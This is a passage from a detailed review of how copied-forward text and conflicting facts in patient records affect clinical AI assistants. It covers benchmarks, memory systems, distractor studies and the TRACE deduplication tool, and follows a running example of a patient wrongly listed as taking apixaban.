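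Finally, the assistant can ask, or suggest that the doctor ask, when Mrs. Doyle last took the drug. Nothing else would reveal whether she has been taking tablets from an old bottle at home. But asking takes the most time, and a patient with slurred speech may not be able to answer.

Patient records contain too many conflicts for an assistant to usefully report them all. In *Towards Error-Free EHRs* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026), trained annotators compared 105 notes about intensive care patients with the structured data and found 2,195 statements that the data did not support, or about 21 per note. Discharge summaries averaged 38. Few doctors would read 38 warnings about one document, and the important ones would be hard to find.

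Automated checks also raise false alarms. *CliniCIRCA* (Zhang, Ishfaq and colleagues, 2026) used an LLM judge to look for errors in 52 summaries of psychiatric patients' histories. The judge flagged 262 errors, of which human reviewers upheld 39, leaving an average of about four false alarms per summary. It was much better at identifying which summaries contained any error. A checker that uses a similar judge to find conflicts within a record could have the same problem, though these results concern errors in summaries.

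A sensible compromise is to report a conflict only when it bears on the question and could change what the doctor does. The doctor treating a possible stroke needs to know about the apixaban, but not about a mistyped date for the gallbladder operation. The drawback is that the software must decide what matters, and it will sometimes be wrong.

### When the patient contradicts the record

What patients say can also conflict with their records. Many general-purpose memory systems for chatbots replace an older fact with whatever the user said last. Pugh, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Clinical Discrepancies in Health Coaching Agents*, consider this unsafe in medicine. Their system, built at the health technology company Verily, stores patients' statements separately from the clinical record and compares the two. It labels each new statement as an agreement, a contradiction, a gap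 in the record, or irrelevant to care. If Mrs. Doyle told a coaching chatbot that she still took apixaban every morning, the system should label this a contradiction, flag it as a safety risk, and keep both versions.

Pugh and colleagues tested the system on 675 coaching sessions with 26 patients, which combined real text-message conversations with synthetic medical scenarios. When given accurate statements to compare, it detected 84.4% of the discrepancies they had designed and 86.7% of those they had marked as critical to safety. Performance fell by 13.6% when the system first had to extract the statements from the conversations, mainly because extraction lost clinical details. Pugh and colleagues did not test what should happen after a flag, such as alerting a doctor or asking the patient a follow-up question.

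### Checking notes against structured data

The 105 notes that Kwon and colleagues annotated form a test called EHR-ReasonCon, released in May 2026. They come from MIMIC-III, a public database of de-identified intensive care records from a Boston hospital. The annotators compared 8,042 items in the notes with tables of laboratory results, prescriptions, vital signs and similar data, and labeled 5,847 consistent and 2,195 inconsistent. Checking many of these items takes more than matching a number. For example, to check a statement that a patient's blood pressure recovered after fluids, an annotator has to find when the fluids were given and compare the readings before and after.

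Kwon and colleagues also built a program, EHR-Inspector, that does this with a language model in four steps:

1. It splits the note by topic and turns expressions such as "postoperative day 3" into dates.
2. It picks out the items that the tables could contain.
3. It labels each item as past, active or planned, and keeps only the active ones.
4. It searches the tables for evidence about each remaining item and labels it consistent or inconsistent.

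The third step filters out past and future events because the tables mostly cover the current hospital stay. Suppose Mrs. Doyle's latest inpatient note mentions her 2009 gallbladder operation, a plan to reconsider apixaban in January, and the phrase "on apixaban". Without the filter, the program would look for the operation and the future prescription, find neither, and report two false conflicts. With the filter, it checks only "on apixaban" and finds no current order for the drug.

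In a test on a smaller set of notes, removing the filter lowered precision from 72.3% to 62.9% and raised recall slightly, from 77.4% to 80.0%. But the filter also keeps false statements about the past from being checked. The program would have skipped the "PE" carried forward for nearly ten years in Hirschtick's case, because it would have counted as past history.

The table gives scores for EHR-Inspector and an earlier program, CheckEHR, both running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Recall is the share of annotated items that the program found and labeled correctly. Precision is the share of items the program picked out that it labeled correctly.

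| Type of note | EHR-Inspector: recall | EHR-Inspector: precision | CheckEHR: recall | CheckEHR: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summaries | 77.4% | 71.7% | 48.8% | 65.1% |
| Physicians' notes | 79.6% | 71.8% | 28.1% | 35.9% |
| Nursing notes | 72.5% | 71.6% | 38.1% | 64.5% |

These scores come from a lenient grader that accepts any clinically reasonable match. A strict grader lowered EHR-Inspector's scores by 6 to 9 points. The scores also don't show what share of the conflicts EHR-Inspector catches, because they count correctly labeled consistent items as well as conflicts. About 84% of the items in physicians' notes were consistent, so a program that found every item and called them all consistent would have a recall of about 84% on those notes without detecting any conflicts.

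Its most common mistake was to reach a conclusion before searching enough of the tables. Even a correct "inconsistent" label shows only that the note and the tables disagree, so someone still has to work out which is wrong.

### Medication reconciliation

Hospitals already handle conflicts like Mrs. Doyle's through medication reconciliation, in which a clinician compiles the best possible history of what the patient takes, compares it with other lists, and resolves the differences. *AI-Based Automation for Medication Reconciliation* (Tabja Bortesi, Becerra and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 studies that used AI for some part of this work. All 94 dealt with compiling the history, only two also identified discrepancies, and none resolved them. The search ended in June 2024, so the review misses most work with recent language models.

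In a newer experiment, Pator (2026, *Serialisation Strategy Matters*) tested whether models can read a medication list at all by giving five models the records of 200 synthetic patients and asking which drugs were active. Each model saw every record in four formats: the raw data file, a table, plain sentences with the active drugs first under their own heading, and a timeline from oldest to newest. The score, F1, combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect. The results table leaves out the smallest model, which did worse than the three shown in every format, and one that produced no usable answers.

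| Format | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data file | 0.725 | 0.918 | 0.996 |
| Table | 0.875 | 0.925 | 0.987 |
| Plain sentences, active drugs first | 0.915 | 0.947 | 0.985 |
| Timeline | 0.859 | 0.923 | 0.874 |

The small models did best with plain sentences, probably partly because that format already separated the active drugs from the old ones. The largest model did best with the raw file and worst with the timeline, and it scored zero on the timeline for 25 of the 200 patients. Models generally left out active drugs more often than they added wrong ones, and the smaller models began to miss many once a patient took more than about seven to ten drugs.

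All five models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may be less sensitive to format. The more important limit is that Pator took the list's own "active" field as the truth, so the experiment measures how well models read a list but not whether the list is right. For Mrs. Doyle, the answer scored as correct would be that she does not take apixaban, even if she were still taking it.

### Memory that tracks whether a fact still holds

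Software can extract facts from the record in advance and track which ones still apply, rather than sort out conflicts each time a doctor asks a question. The model then reads these stored facts, called a memory, instead of the notes.

In *MedCache* (Chan, Wu and colleagues, 2026), every fact has a source and a validity interval, the period during which the fact holds. The system's memory of Mrs. Doyle would include "takes apixaban", valid until the bleed in March. The system would leave this fact out when asked about her current drugs and include it when asked about her treatment history.

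Chan and colleagues first tested eight existing systems with multiple-choice questions about 91 patients with long hospital histories. Outdated evidence was the largest category of error in seven of the eight, accounting for 54% to 80% of their errors. When asked for a patient's latest result on a blood clotting test, for example, three systems gave 102.8 seconds, an earlier result from the same hospital stay, instead of the correct 38.6.

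MedCache answered 93.6% of the 188 questions correctly, compared with 70.5% for a model that read the raw record. The best existing system scored 91.5%, only about four questions fewer, but it read 3.6 times as much text. In a separate run, MedCache's accuracy fell from 92.0% to 84.0% without the step that tracks validity. On questions that involved several points in time, it fell from 93.5% to 71.7%, though there were only 46 of these.

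Chan and colleagues also inserted up to 20 outdated laboratory values and 100 facts from unrelated specialties into each record, keeping the questions the same. MedCache's accuracy stayed at 70.8%, while a standard retrieval system fell from 54.2% to 20.8% and a model reading the full record fell from 41.7% to 33.3%. On two other sets of questions, based on tidy notes, reading the full notes was more accurate than MedCache, at 75.2% against 63.2% on one and 82.3% against 44.0% on the other. Extracting facts in advance, as MedCache does, loses detail, so it helps mainly when the record is cluttered.

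The newest entry does not always replace an older one. A new drug may be an addition to the old one, and a note written today may describe something from last year. *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* (Haghifam, Rajabi and colleagues, 2026) describes STAM, a system that uses a language model to decide whether each new entry replaces an older one. STAM keeps current facts in one store and moves replaced ones to another, with the reason for the change and a link to the newer fact. It also looks for related facts that may no longer apply. Since the team stopped Mrs. Doyle's apixaban, for example, STAM should check whether any plan to monitor her on the drug still applies.

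On a set of synthetic patient histories, STAM recognized 53.9% of the cases in which a new fact replaced an old one, compared with 28.6% for a fixed rule. It wrongly marked 7.6% of facts as outdated, compared with 17.6% for the rule. Haghifam and colleagues used a very small model for this step, and a larger one might do better.

Better tracking did not always produce better answers. GPT-5 scored higher on three of four tests when given as much of the raw record as would fit than it did with STAM, and the fourth was close to a tie. Keeping the old facts clearly helped on one test, where GPT-5's score fell from 85.3 to 53.5 when it saw only the current ones.

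*ClinicalBench* (Stinard, 2026) shows a much larger gain on a set of 400 questions about 43 real hospital patients. On the 50 questions about a patient's current state, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 18% when it read all the notes and 70% when it received extracted facts labeled as past, current or future. For the 70% result, the software was also given the type of question. Stinard has founded a company that may use the technology.

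Much of this gap probably comes from the grading. Stinard's grading software looked for keywords in the answers and agreed with a physician's verdict only 54% of the time. Haghifam and colleagues ran the same 50 questions with GPT-5 as the grader. GPT-5 scored 62% when it read the full notes and 66% with STAM, but the difference was not significant. Even a small open model that read the full notes scored 50%.

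All of these memories depend on dating facts correctly, and copying gives an old fact a new date. If the software treated "on apixaban" in an October note as an October observation, it could reopen the interval that closed in March. Pissarra and Souza (2026), in *Generated Context versus Governed State*, propose recording separate times for when something happened, when someone documented it, when the system received it and when the system took it into account. For the October note, the event would be dated February and the documentation October. That would prevent the mistake, but a person or program would first have to discover that the phrase dates from February. Pissarra and Souza work for a company that sells this kind of infrastructure, and they report no test of their proposal.

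### Synthetic conflicts and real charts

Conflicts in synthetic tests are simpler than those in Mrs. Doyle's record. Researchers usually plant a known change or an outdated value with its correct date, so the test has one right answer. In her record, the false statement appears eleven times under new dates and several authors' names, and the correct information may not be there at all. An old sentence with today's date is much harder to rule out than an old laboratory value with its correct date.

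EHR-ReasonCon and ClinicalBench use real notes, but neither separates copied statements from typed ones, so their results can't show how often a model repeats a copied error. Real notes also make it hard to write a reliable answer key. Stinard's own review found that 56% of ClinicalBench's reference answers were defective, often because software had taken "history of" heart failure to mean the illness was over, even though doctors use the phrase for a chronic condition.

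ClinicalBench and Chan and colleagues' test draw on MIMIC-IV. Kwon and colleagues chose its predecessor, MIMIC-III, partly because MIMIC-IV lacks physicians' and nurses' notes, including the daily progress notes where copying is heaviest. None of these studies tested a model on contradictions that clinicians had created by copying notes forward. The 58 temporal errors that Grattan and colleagues found in the Oregon intensive care notes would suit such a test, because a reviewer has already checked them against the rest of the record.

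## Does a cluttered record change a model's clinical advice?

No published study seems to have varied the amount of copied text in real charts and measured how an assistant's diagnosis or treatment advice changed. Such a study could give a model Mrs. Doyle's chart twice, once as it stands and once without the eleven copies of "on apixaban", and ask each time whether she can safely have a clot-dissolving drug. Some researchers have tested models on real charts without altering the clutter. Others have added irrelevant or false sentences, mostly to exam questions, to see whether the answers change.

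Assistants also screen charts, which is a different job from giving advice and goes wrong in a different way.

### Screening charts

A screening assistant flags patients for a clinician to review. A wrong flag takes a few minutes of the clinician's time, but if the assistant misses a patient, nobody may ever notice.

Shah and colleagues report that 81% of clinicians' feedback on ChatEHR's hospice flags at Stanford was positive. For surgical co-management, in which a medical team helps surgeons look after a patient, 77.9% was positive. The standard was lenient, because feedback counted as positive if the clinician agreed that the patient might be, or might become, suitable for a consultation.

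These percentages cover only patients whom the software flagged, so they don't measure how many qualifying patients it missed. Suppose it flags 100 patients for hospice and clinicians agree with 81 of the flags. The agreement rate is 81% whether the software found every patient who qualified or overlooked 40 others and so found only 81 of 121 (67%).

Copied text could cause misses of this kind. A hospital might screen for patients with atrial fibrillation who take no blood thinner, so it can offer them another way to prevent a stroke. Mrs. Doyle probably belongs on that list, but software that relied on the eleven notes would skip her, and no clinician would see the mistake. Stanford tests each automation on records that clinicians have already labeled, and repeats the test when the underlying model changes. These tests can reveal missed patients if the records include enough people who qualify.

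Agreement rates are also hard to compare between automations. Stanford designed its search for infections after surgery to flag too many patients rather than too few, aiming for only 10% of flags to be real infections. Agreement also doesn't always lead to action. Of the patients with confirmed hospice flags, 20% got a referral to inpatient hospice care. The co-management service saw half of its confirmed candidates.

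### Diagnosis from real records

The best-known early test of diagnosis is *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* (Hager, Jungmann and colleagues, 2024). It tested versions of Meta's Llama 2, which are now very old, on the records of 2,400 people who had come to a Boston emergency department with abdominal pain. Each had appendicitis, pancreatitis, or an inflamed gallbladder or colon. On a subset of 80 patients, the models' accuracy was 16 to 25 points below that of four hospital doctors.

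The models often did better with less information. Llama 2 Chat's accuracy on pancreatitis rose by 21.6 points when it was given only the patient's history and laboratory results, without the physical examination or scans. Reordering the examination, laboratory results and scans changed its accuracy on the same disease by up to 18 points, and the best order varied by disease.

Clutter did not cause this effect, because the extra information was relevant and Hager and colleagues had tidied the records. They kept only the first result of each laboratory test and the findings section of each scan report, and they deleted mentions of the diagnosis. The records also had no daily progress notes, where copying is most common. Still, copying forward changes both the amount and the order of text in a chart, and these models were sensitive to both.

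A much stronger model did better than doctors on unedited notes. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, *Science*, 2026) tested OpenAI's o1 on 76 randomly chosen patients from the same Boston hospital. At three stages of the visit, the model and two senior physicians each read the same text and listed up to five possible diagnoses. Two other physicians scored the lists without knowing who had written them. The table shows how often a list included the correct diagnosis or a very close one.

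| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage by a nurse | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Assessment by the emergency doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public (*In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors*, 2026) that the model "works with the messy real-world data of the emergency department". That is a fair description, but the data covered only one visit, not a chart built up over years. According to an earlier version of the study, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), the model read the triage details, the emergency team's notes and test results, and the admission notes. Emergency notes contain relatively little copied text, and nobody ran the same cases with that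 text removed.

The task was also narrower than giving advice. Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey points out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that o1 offered second opinions on diagnosis and did not manage patients. Brodeur and colleagues did test treatment decisions, on five written cases. An early version of o1 had a median score of 89%, and physicians using conventional resources scored 34%. Those cases were tidy summaries, and the researchers warn that results on such material may overstate how well models handle messy data.

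Mrs. Doyle's symptoms in November suggest a stroke whether or not she takes apixaban, so the copied phrase would probably not change the list of diagnoses, but it could easily change the advice about the clot-dissolving drug.

### The whole history or only the evidence

*ObGynLongBench* (Xiang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) varied how much of a real patient's chart the models saw. It contains 1,500 multiple-choice questions about decisions in 976 real pregnancies, with answers based on textbooks and clinical guidelines. The 17 models answered each question three times, once with only the key evidence, once with the records from the day of the decision, and once with the full history up to the decision. The table shows the accuracy of four of them. MedGemma is a small medical model from Google.

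| Model | Key evidence only | Same-day records | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.1% | 67.1% | 68.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 77.4% | 62.3% | 64.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.5% | 58.5% | 59.8% |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 64.0% | 48.1% | 41.3% |

All 17 models did worse with the full history than with only the key evidence, by 7.6 to 22.7 points, and accuracy fell as histories got longer. This is good evidence that models choose worse when they have to find the relevant facts in a real chart. It does not show that copied text caused the drop, because models given only the key evidence did not have to search the history at all, and the average history contained 479 laboratory results and 25 notes. Patients with longer histories may also have had more complicated pregnancies.

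Limiting models to the same day's records did not help much either, since 14 of the 17 were more accurate with the full history, though often only slightly. The best results came from an agent that first worked out what the decision depended on and then searched for that information. In BRIE, however, agentic search did poorly. Xiang and colleagues tested mostly small or inexpensive models, so the strongest current models may lose less accuracy.

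### Exam questions with a sentence added

Researchers can isolate the effect of extra text by asking a model the same exam question with and without it. Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are easily distracted*, added one irrelevant sentence to questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. In one question, a man smells of alcohol, slurs his speech and walks unsteadily. The added sentence says that his aunt's friend carries candy because of her low blood sugar, and GPT-4o answered that the man had low blood sugar.

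Such sentences lowered accuracy by 1.3% to 17.9%, depending on the model. General-purpose open models, whose weights anyone can download, lost about 11%, and proprietary ones lost about 4%. In *EXCISE*, Hong, Son and colleagues (2026) made the test harder by generating many candidate sentences for each question and keeping the one that most misled a reference model. Nine open models lost 19 to 32 points on this harder test.

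Telling a model to ignore irrelevant information barely helped in either study. In one of Hong and colleagues' examples, the model's written reasoning labeled a sentence about a parrot a red herring but still used it as a clue. Blocking the model's attention to the added sentence, so that the sentence could not influence the answer, restored accuracy almost to its original level.

Hong and colleagues' software tries to find these sentences automatically. It blocks a sentence only if the sentence both influences the answer and fits poorly with the rest of the case. Three models regained 16.7 to 22.8 points with the software, but scores fell by about two points on questions with nothing added. It would probably do little about copied text, because a line such as "on apixaban" fits the case of a patient with atrial fibrillation.

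Strong models were also less affected by irrelevant text that looks more like a patient record. In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026), models interpreted a chest X-ray alongside up to five earlier reports on unrelated problems. MedGemma 1.5's score fell from 0.85 to 0.71 as reports were added, while the most advanced models' scores changed least.

### False statements

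Outdated text is a different problem because it bears directly on the question and is wrong. The closest large experiment is *MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026), which took 10,932 medical questions, mostly from exams and other existing tests, and added a false statement in support of a wrong answer. Average accuracy across 11 model configurations fell from 71.1% to 38.0%. With the false statements added, models got 51.5% of the questions they had originally answered correctly wrong.

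Statements presented as the patient's own belief overturned 18.5% of correct answers, plain assertions overturned 65.2%, and statements attributed to an authority, such as a guideline or a discharge note, overturned 69.5%. Copied sentences in a chart have this kind of authority because they appear in notes that clinicians have signed.

The content of Zhou and colleagues' statements differs from that of copied text, though. Many of the statements misstate a medical rule, such as the threshold for a treatment, so a model could reject them using its medical knowledge. A model could not use that knowledge to work out that Mrs. Doyle stopped apixaban in March. On the other hand, the researchers wrote every statement to push the model toward a particular wrong answer, and most copied text does not do that.

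The models did much better when they saw a true statement supporting the correct answer as well as a false one for each wrong answer. Accuracy was then 70.5%, almost the same as with no added text. The models still abandoned 18.7% of their originally correct answers, but the true statement helped them with questions they had first got wrong. Mrs. Doyle's chart is closer to this mixed version, as long as the model sees the March discharge summary as well as the later notes.

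A warning that the added text might be false or outdated lowered the share of overturned answers by 10 to 14 points, but many errors remained. Letting Gemini 3.1 Pro search the web lowered the share far more, from 81.5% to 16.1% on one especially difficult set of questions. But a web search can't settle a fact about one patient. For Mrs. Doyle, the equivalent would be a search of her medication orders and older notes.

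### Invented patient stories

*From Fuzzy Speech to Medical Insight* (Mama, Sheri and colleagues, 2025) is one of two studies that used rambling patient stories instead of exam questions. It used 3,600 sets of invented descriptions, each giving the same symptoms plainly, with some digressions and with many. The accuracy of BERT, a small language model, fell from 98.3% on the plain version to 79.2% on the most rambling one. Flan-T5 fell from 97.1% to 87.1%. Comparing versions of the same case is the right design, but both models are far weaker than those in current assistants.

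Shen, Wu and Yu (2025), in *AI-MASLD Metabolic Dysfunction and Information Steatosis of Large Language Models*, tested four newer models on 20 invented stories and had two physicians score the answers. On average, the models did worst at separating medical facts from irrelevant detail. GPT-4o also failed to connect a swollen, painful leg with shortness of breath, a combination that suggests a clot has reached the lungs. The study didn't include plain versions of the stories for comparison, so the models may have failed because the cases were hard rather than because the stories rambled.

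### Copied text in real charts

Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, came closest to testing whether a cluttered record changes a model's clinical advice. They took the charts of 300 patients from MIMIC-III and added extra notes, which then made up 5% to 50% of the text. Depending on the version, these notes contained text copied from the patient's earlier notes, templated text, or summaries written by a language model. A model then wrote a hospital course summary from each version.

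Copied and templated text hardly changed the summaries' scores, even when it made up half the chart. The model-written notes lowered the scores slightly. Repetition alone may therefore do little harm, at least to summaries.

Liu and colleagues had models summarize charts rather than give clinical advice, and their scores would be a poor guide to how that advice might change. The scores measured a summary's overall quality and its similarity to the physician's version, so one wrong drug would hardly affect them. They did not detectably change even when unsupported diagnoses that the researchers had planted appeared in the summaries. The original charts also contained whatever text clinicians had already copied, so the experiment compared cluttered charts with more cluttered ones. Other researchers have removed repeated text from real notes, but they measured how well models predict patients'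 outcomes rather than how they recommend treatment.

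## Does removing copied text before the model reads it help?

Removing repeated text from a record (deduplication) means a model needs much less computation to read it. In the most detailed test with a language model, accuracy stayed about the same. Nobody seems to have shown that deduplication makes an assistant more accurate, and it still leaves one copy of any false statement in the record.

### Earlier methods

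Researchers first removed repetition because it distorted their statistics. Text-mining software looks for terms that often occur together across thousands of notes, so a sentence that doctors copied eleven times counts as eleven observations. In *Redundancy in Electronic Health Record Corpora*, Cohen, Elhadad and Elhadad compared two remedies. One kept only each patient's last note, and the other, fingerprinting, searched for short strings that notes had in common and left out the redundant notes. Fingerprinting gave significantly better results because it kept more of the data. Keeping only the last note would be dangerous for Mrs. Doyle, because it would keep the newest note, which includes "on apixaban", and discard the March discharge summary.

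Comparing notes by edit distance is accurate but slow. *Identifying and Characterizing Highly Similar Notes in Big Clinical Note Datasets* (Gabriel, Kuo and colleagues, 2018) describes software that searched 1.5 million notes from San Diego for near-duplicates. The software split each note into every run of four consecutive words. The similarity of two notes was the number of runs they shared, divided by the number of distinct runs in the pair. To avoid comparing all of the more than one trillion pairs, the software used a technique called MinHash to reduce each note to a short list of numbers that were likely to match those of similar notes. It then compared in full only the notes whose lists partly matched. The search took 36.3 hours. At a similarity threshold of 0.7, about a fifth of the notes had a near-duplicate.

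This measure can miss obvious copying in short notes. The two notes that Mrs. Doyle's resident wrote on Monday and Tuesday are 87.5% similar by edit distance. Each contains 21 four-word runs, but they share only nine of 33 distinct runs, so their similarity by this measure is 0.27, below the lowest threshold that Gabriel and colleagues tried (0.4). Whole-note methods also have to either keep a near-duplicate with all its repetition or delete it along with any new sentence it contains.

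Another approach is to flag new information. The software in *Detecting Clinically Relevant New Information in Clinical Notes Across Specialties and Settings* learned which pairs of words occurred in a patient's earlier notes, then marked sentences with unfamiliar pairs. It found 87% of the statements that readers had marked as new and relevant, but the readers had marked only 62% of the statements it flagged. The readers, four medical students, agreed only moderately on what counted as new (kappa 0.53).

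Developers also remove duplicates from the text they use to train language models. *Clinical Text Deduplication Practices for Efficient Pretraining and Improved Clinical Tasks* (2023) cites evidence that this does no harm with ordinary text. Liu, Capurro and colleagues (2022) provide the main early evidence on clinical predictions in *"Note Bloat" Impacts Deep Learning-Based NLP Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks*. They applied two deduplication methods to hospital notes from a public database and tested models on four prediction tasks. Removing the repetition usually did little harm, and in some circumstances it improved the predictions significantly. Adding duplicates of notes could also turn correct predictions into wrong ones. However, they had trained these models on the notes for particular predictions, so the general-purpose model in an assistant may react differently.

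### How TRACE works

Methods that only compare texts tend to miss templates, because a template may appear just once in a patient's record. The software behind Stanford's 47.3% figure, TRACE (Template Reuse And Copied Elements), also uses Epic's logs of where each note's text came from. Cahoon and colleagues describe these steps:

1. TRACE looks up in the logs which templates and earlier notes the author drew on.
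2. It compares the finished note with each source. It finds the longest run of characters that the two share, then searches the text on either side of that run in the same way.
3. It joins runs that only spaces separate, then ignores any run shorter than 50 characters, so that headings and short phrases stay in the note.
4. It deletes templated text everywhere. Of copied text, it keeps the first copy and deletes the later ones.
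5. It then applies a frequency rule to all notes, which also covers those without logs. The rule splits notes into sentences and paragraphs and considers only pieces with at least 50 characters, not counting spaces. Text found in more than five patients' notes counts as templated, and text that appears more than once in a single patient's notes counts as copied. TRACE deletes both as in step 4.

Suppose Mrs. Doyle's record contains only the three notes below. The sentence about her heart and lungs comes from a template, and the cardiologist started the October note by copying forward the February note.

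| Note | Before TRACE | After TRACE |
|---|---|---|
| February clinic note | Long-standing atrial fibrillation, on apixaban to lower her stroke risk. Heart sounds normal, lungs clear on both sides, no swelling of the ankles. Walks a mile a day. | Long-standing atrial fibrillation, on apixaban to lower her stroke risk. Walks a mile a day. |
| March discharge summary | Bleeding stomach ulcer. Stopped apixaban. | Bleeding stomach ulcer. Stopped apixaban. |
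| October clinic note | Long-standing atrial fibrillation, on apixaban to lower her stroke risk. Heart sounds normal, lungs clear on both sides, no swelling of the ankles. Knee pain since August. | Knee pain since August. |

The logs link both clinic notes to the template, so TRACE deletes the 74-character examination sentence from both. The logs also link October's note to February's. The longest run of text these two notes share covers their first two sentences, and the remaining text ("Walks a mile a day" and "Knee pain since August") has no long run in common. TRACE therefore deletes the apixaban sentence from October's note and keeps it in February's. The record shrinks by 59%, from 379 characters to 156.

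If the cardiologist had changed "her stroke risk" to "her risk of stroke" in October, the frequency rule would miss the sentence, because it looks for identical sentences. TRACE would still use the logs to remove the 59 matching characters before the change, but it would leave the fragment "risk of stroke". If the cardiologist had pasted only "atrial fibrillation, on apixaban" into a newly written note, both copies would stay, because that phrase has only 32 characters.

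The frequency rule can also delete facts. Suppose doctors wrote the exact sentence "Started apixaban 5 mg twice daily for newly diagnosed atrial fibrillation" for six patients. TRACE would treat it as templated and remove it from all six records without leaving a copy. Cahoon and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may remove relevant findings, such as those from physical examinations that doctors record with checkboxes. In Mrs. Doyle's case, a model could no longer answer whether her ankles were swollen in February, although the templated finding might have been unreliable anyway.

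### Does TRACE remove the right text?

The 47.3% figure comes from the full histories of 1,000 patients. TRACE removed less from records that covered a shorter period or a single condition: 24% for liver transplant patients, 31% for pregnancies and 30% for hospital stays. In MIMIC-III it removed only 12%, probably in part because that database has no logs.

To check whether the deleted text was templated, two physicians reviewed 450 passages without knowing how the researchers had chosen them. Some came from TRACE's logs, some from its frequency rule, and some were random. The physicians judged that the notes' authors had written 0.3% to 6.6% of the characters that TRACE flagged, compared with 15% to 24% of the characters in the random passages. They could not tell where another 7% to 16% of the flagged characters came from.

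In a second check, annotators marked the templated passages in 100 notes, and TRACE found 86% of the characters in them. This figure may be too high, because the annotators worked from the same logged templates as the software.

Cahoon and colleagues did not directly check how well their method detected copied text. This gap matters more because 77% of the flagged characters were copied rather than templated. The researchers had no reliable answer key, because a copied passage can be as short as one word and two notes can share short phrases by chance. They also argue that mistakes matter less for copied text than for templated text, because the first copy stays in the record. The first copy does preserve the fact, but a mistake can still delete the copy with the right date.

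### Does accuracy change?

Cahoon and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro extract facts from the original notes and from the shortened ones, then compared its answers with those of clinicians. For 276 liver transplant patients, it looked for 13 conditions, such as cirrhosis and hepatitis C. For 100 births, it looked for seven facts, such as the number of earlier caesarean sections. With TRACE, the average F1 score rose by 0.004 for the transplant patients and fell by 0.009 for the births. Neither change was statistically significant. Deleting the same amount of text at random gave worse results, so the text TRACE removed was less useful than average.

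They also tested four predictions: survival after a liver transplant, heavy bleeding after birth, and return to the hospital within 30 days at Stanford and, separately, in MIMIC-III. Removing copied text changed F1 by between -0.011 and +0.018. The largest gain, for bleeding, almost disappeared when they raised the minimum passage length from 50 to 75 characters, so it is weak evidence of an improvement. The predictions were poor with either version of the notes, with F1 from 0.22 to 0.57. If a model predicts badly from the full text, a similar score on the shortened text does little to show that nothing important was removed.

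All these results were noninferior with a margin of 0.05 in F1. The researchers chose the margin after seeing the first results, which is normally a serious weakness, but it probably made little difference here. The least certain result, for survival, was compatible with a loss of at most about 0.03, so a margin of 0.04 would have led to the same conclusion.

A model's mistakes can change in kind even when its F1 score stays similar. With TRACE, the Stanford readmission model caught 68% of the patients who came back, up from 63%, but the share of its warnings that were right fell from 52% to 48%. For bleeding after birth, TRACE led to fewer cases caught (53% instead of 59%) but also fewer false alarms. The models ranked patients by risk about equally well with either version of the notes, so these changes may come mostly from where the cutoff for a warning fell. A hospital using such a model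 would still need to reset the cutoff after switching to shortened notes.

TRACE therefore made the input much shorter and kept accuracy about the same, but did not clearly improve it. Some improvement would have been plausible because, for the bleeding and readmission predictions, the software used only the latest 32,000 tokens of each record, so removing copies left room for older notes. Perhaps those notes added little, or perhaps repetition does not affect current models much, which would fit the small effect Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci found when they added copied text to charts.

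### How much money it saves

Model providers charge by the token, so shorter records cost less to read. The full records in the sample averaged roughly 466,000 tokens per patient, and TRACE removed an average of 220,167 of them. At $2 per million tokens, this would cut the cost of a query that reads the whole record by $0.44, from about $0.93 to $0.49.

The table uses list prices from September 2026. The last column assumes one query for each of Stanford's roughly two million visits and stays a year, and subtracts the cost of running TRACE.

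| Model | Price per million input tokens | Saving per query | Net saving in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $0.75 | $0.17 | $0.33 million |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $2.00 | $0.44 | $0.89 million |
| Claude Opus 5 | $5.00 | $1.10 | $2.25 million |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10.00 | $2.20 | $4.52 million |

Processing the 1,000 patients with TRACE cost $4.47. Cahoon and colleagues estimate that processing all three million patients in Stanford's database would cost $13,403, plus about $1,200 a year for new notes. These figures exclude storage and other operating costs.

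The estimated savings are probably too high for a real assistant, because the calculation assumes that every query reads the patient's entire history. About 35% of ChatEHR's queries came to fewer than 120,000 tokens, so TRACE could not remove 220,000 tokens from them. A few very long records also pull up the average. TRACE would save much less in an assistant that uses retrieval, which already shortens the input. The estimate also ignores the discounts that providers give for sending a model the same text repeatedly.

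A hospital could use the space freed by removing copied text for treatment guidelines or more of the patient's history, or spend the savings on a stronger model. Removing duplicates before retrieval might also keep near-identical passages from taking up most of the 50 places in a search result, but Cahoon and colleagues did not test this.

### Which copy to keep

TRACE keeps the first copy of each passage, so a statement keeps its oldest date even if a doctor repeated it last week. In the three-note example, the newest statement about apixaban is October's, which is wrong. TRACE leaves "on apixaban" only in the February note, so the newest statement becomes the March decision to stop the drug. A model that goes by the most recent statement would then give the right answer.

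But the same rule can mislead if someone has checked the fact again. Suppose a doctor restarted the apixaban in August and copied the February sentence into the new note because it was true again. TRACE would delete the August copy, and the March decision would look like the latest information. If Mrs. Doyle then had a stroke, an assistant could wrongly answer that she takes no blood thinner.

Keeping only the first copy also causes trouble when an assistant reads just part of the record. If a patient's penicillin allergy appears in identical wording in every note since 2015, TRACE leaves only the 2015 copy. A doctor who then limits the search to the last two years would get a record with no mention of the allergy. A hospital could avoid this by selecting the period first and removing copies afterwards, but then it would have to run the software for each query instead of once in advance.

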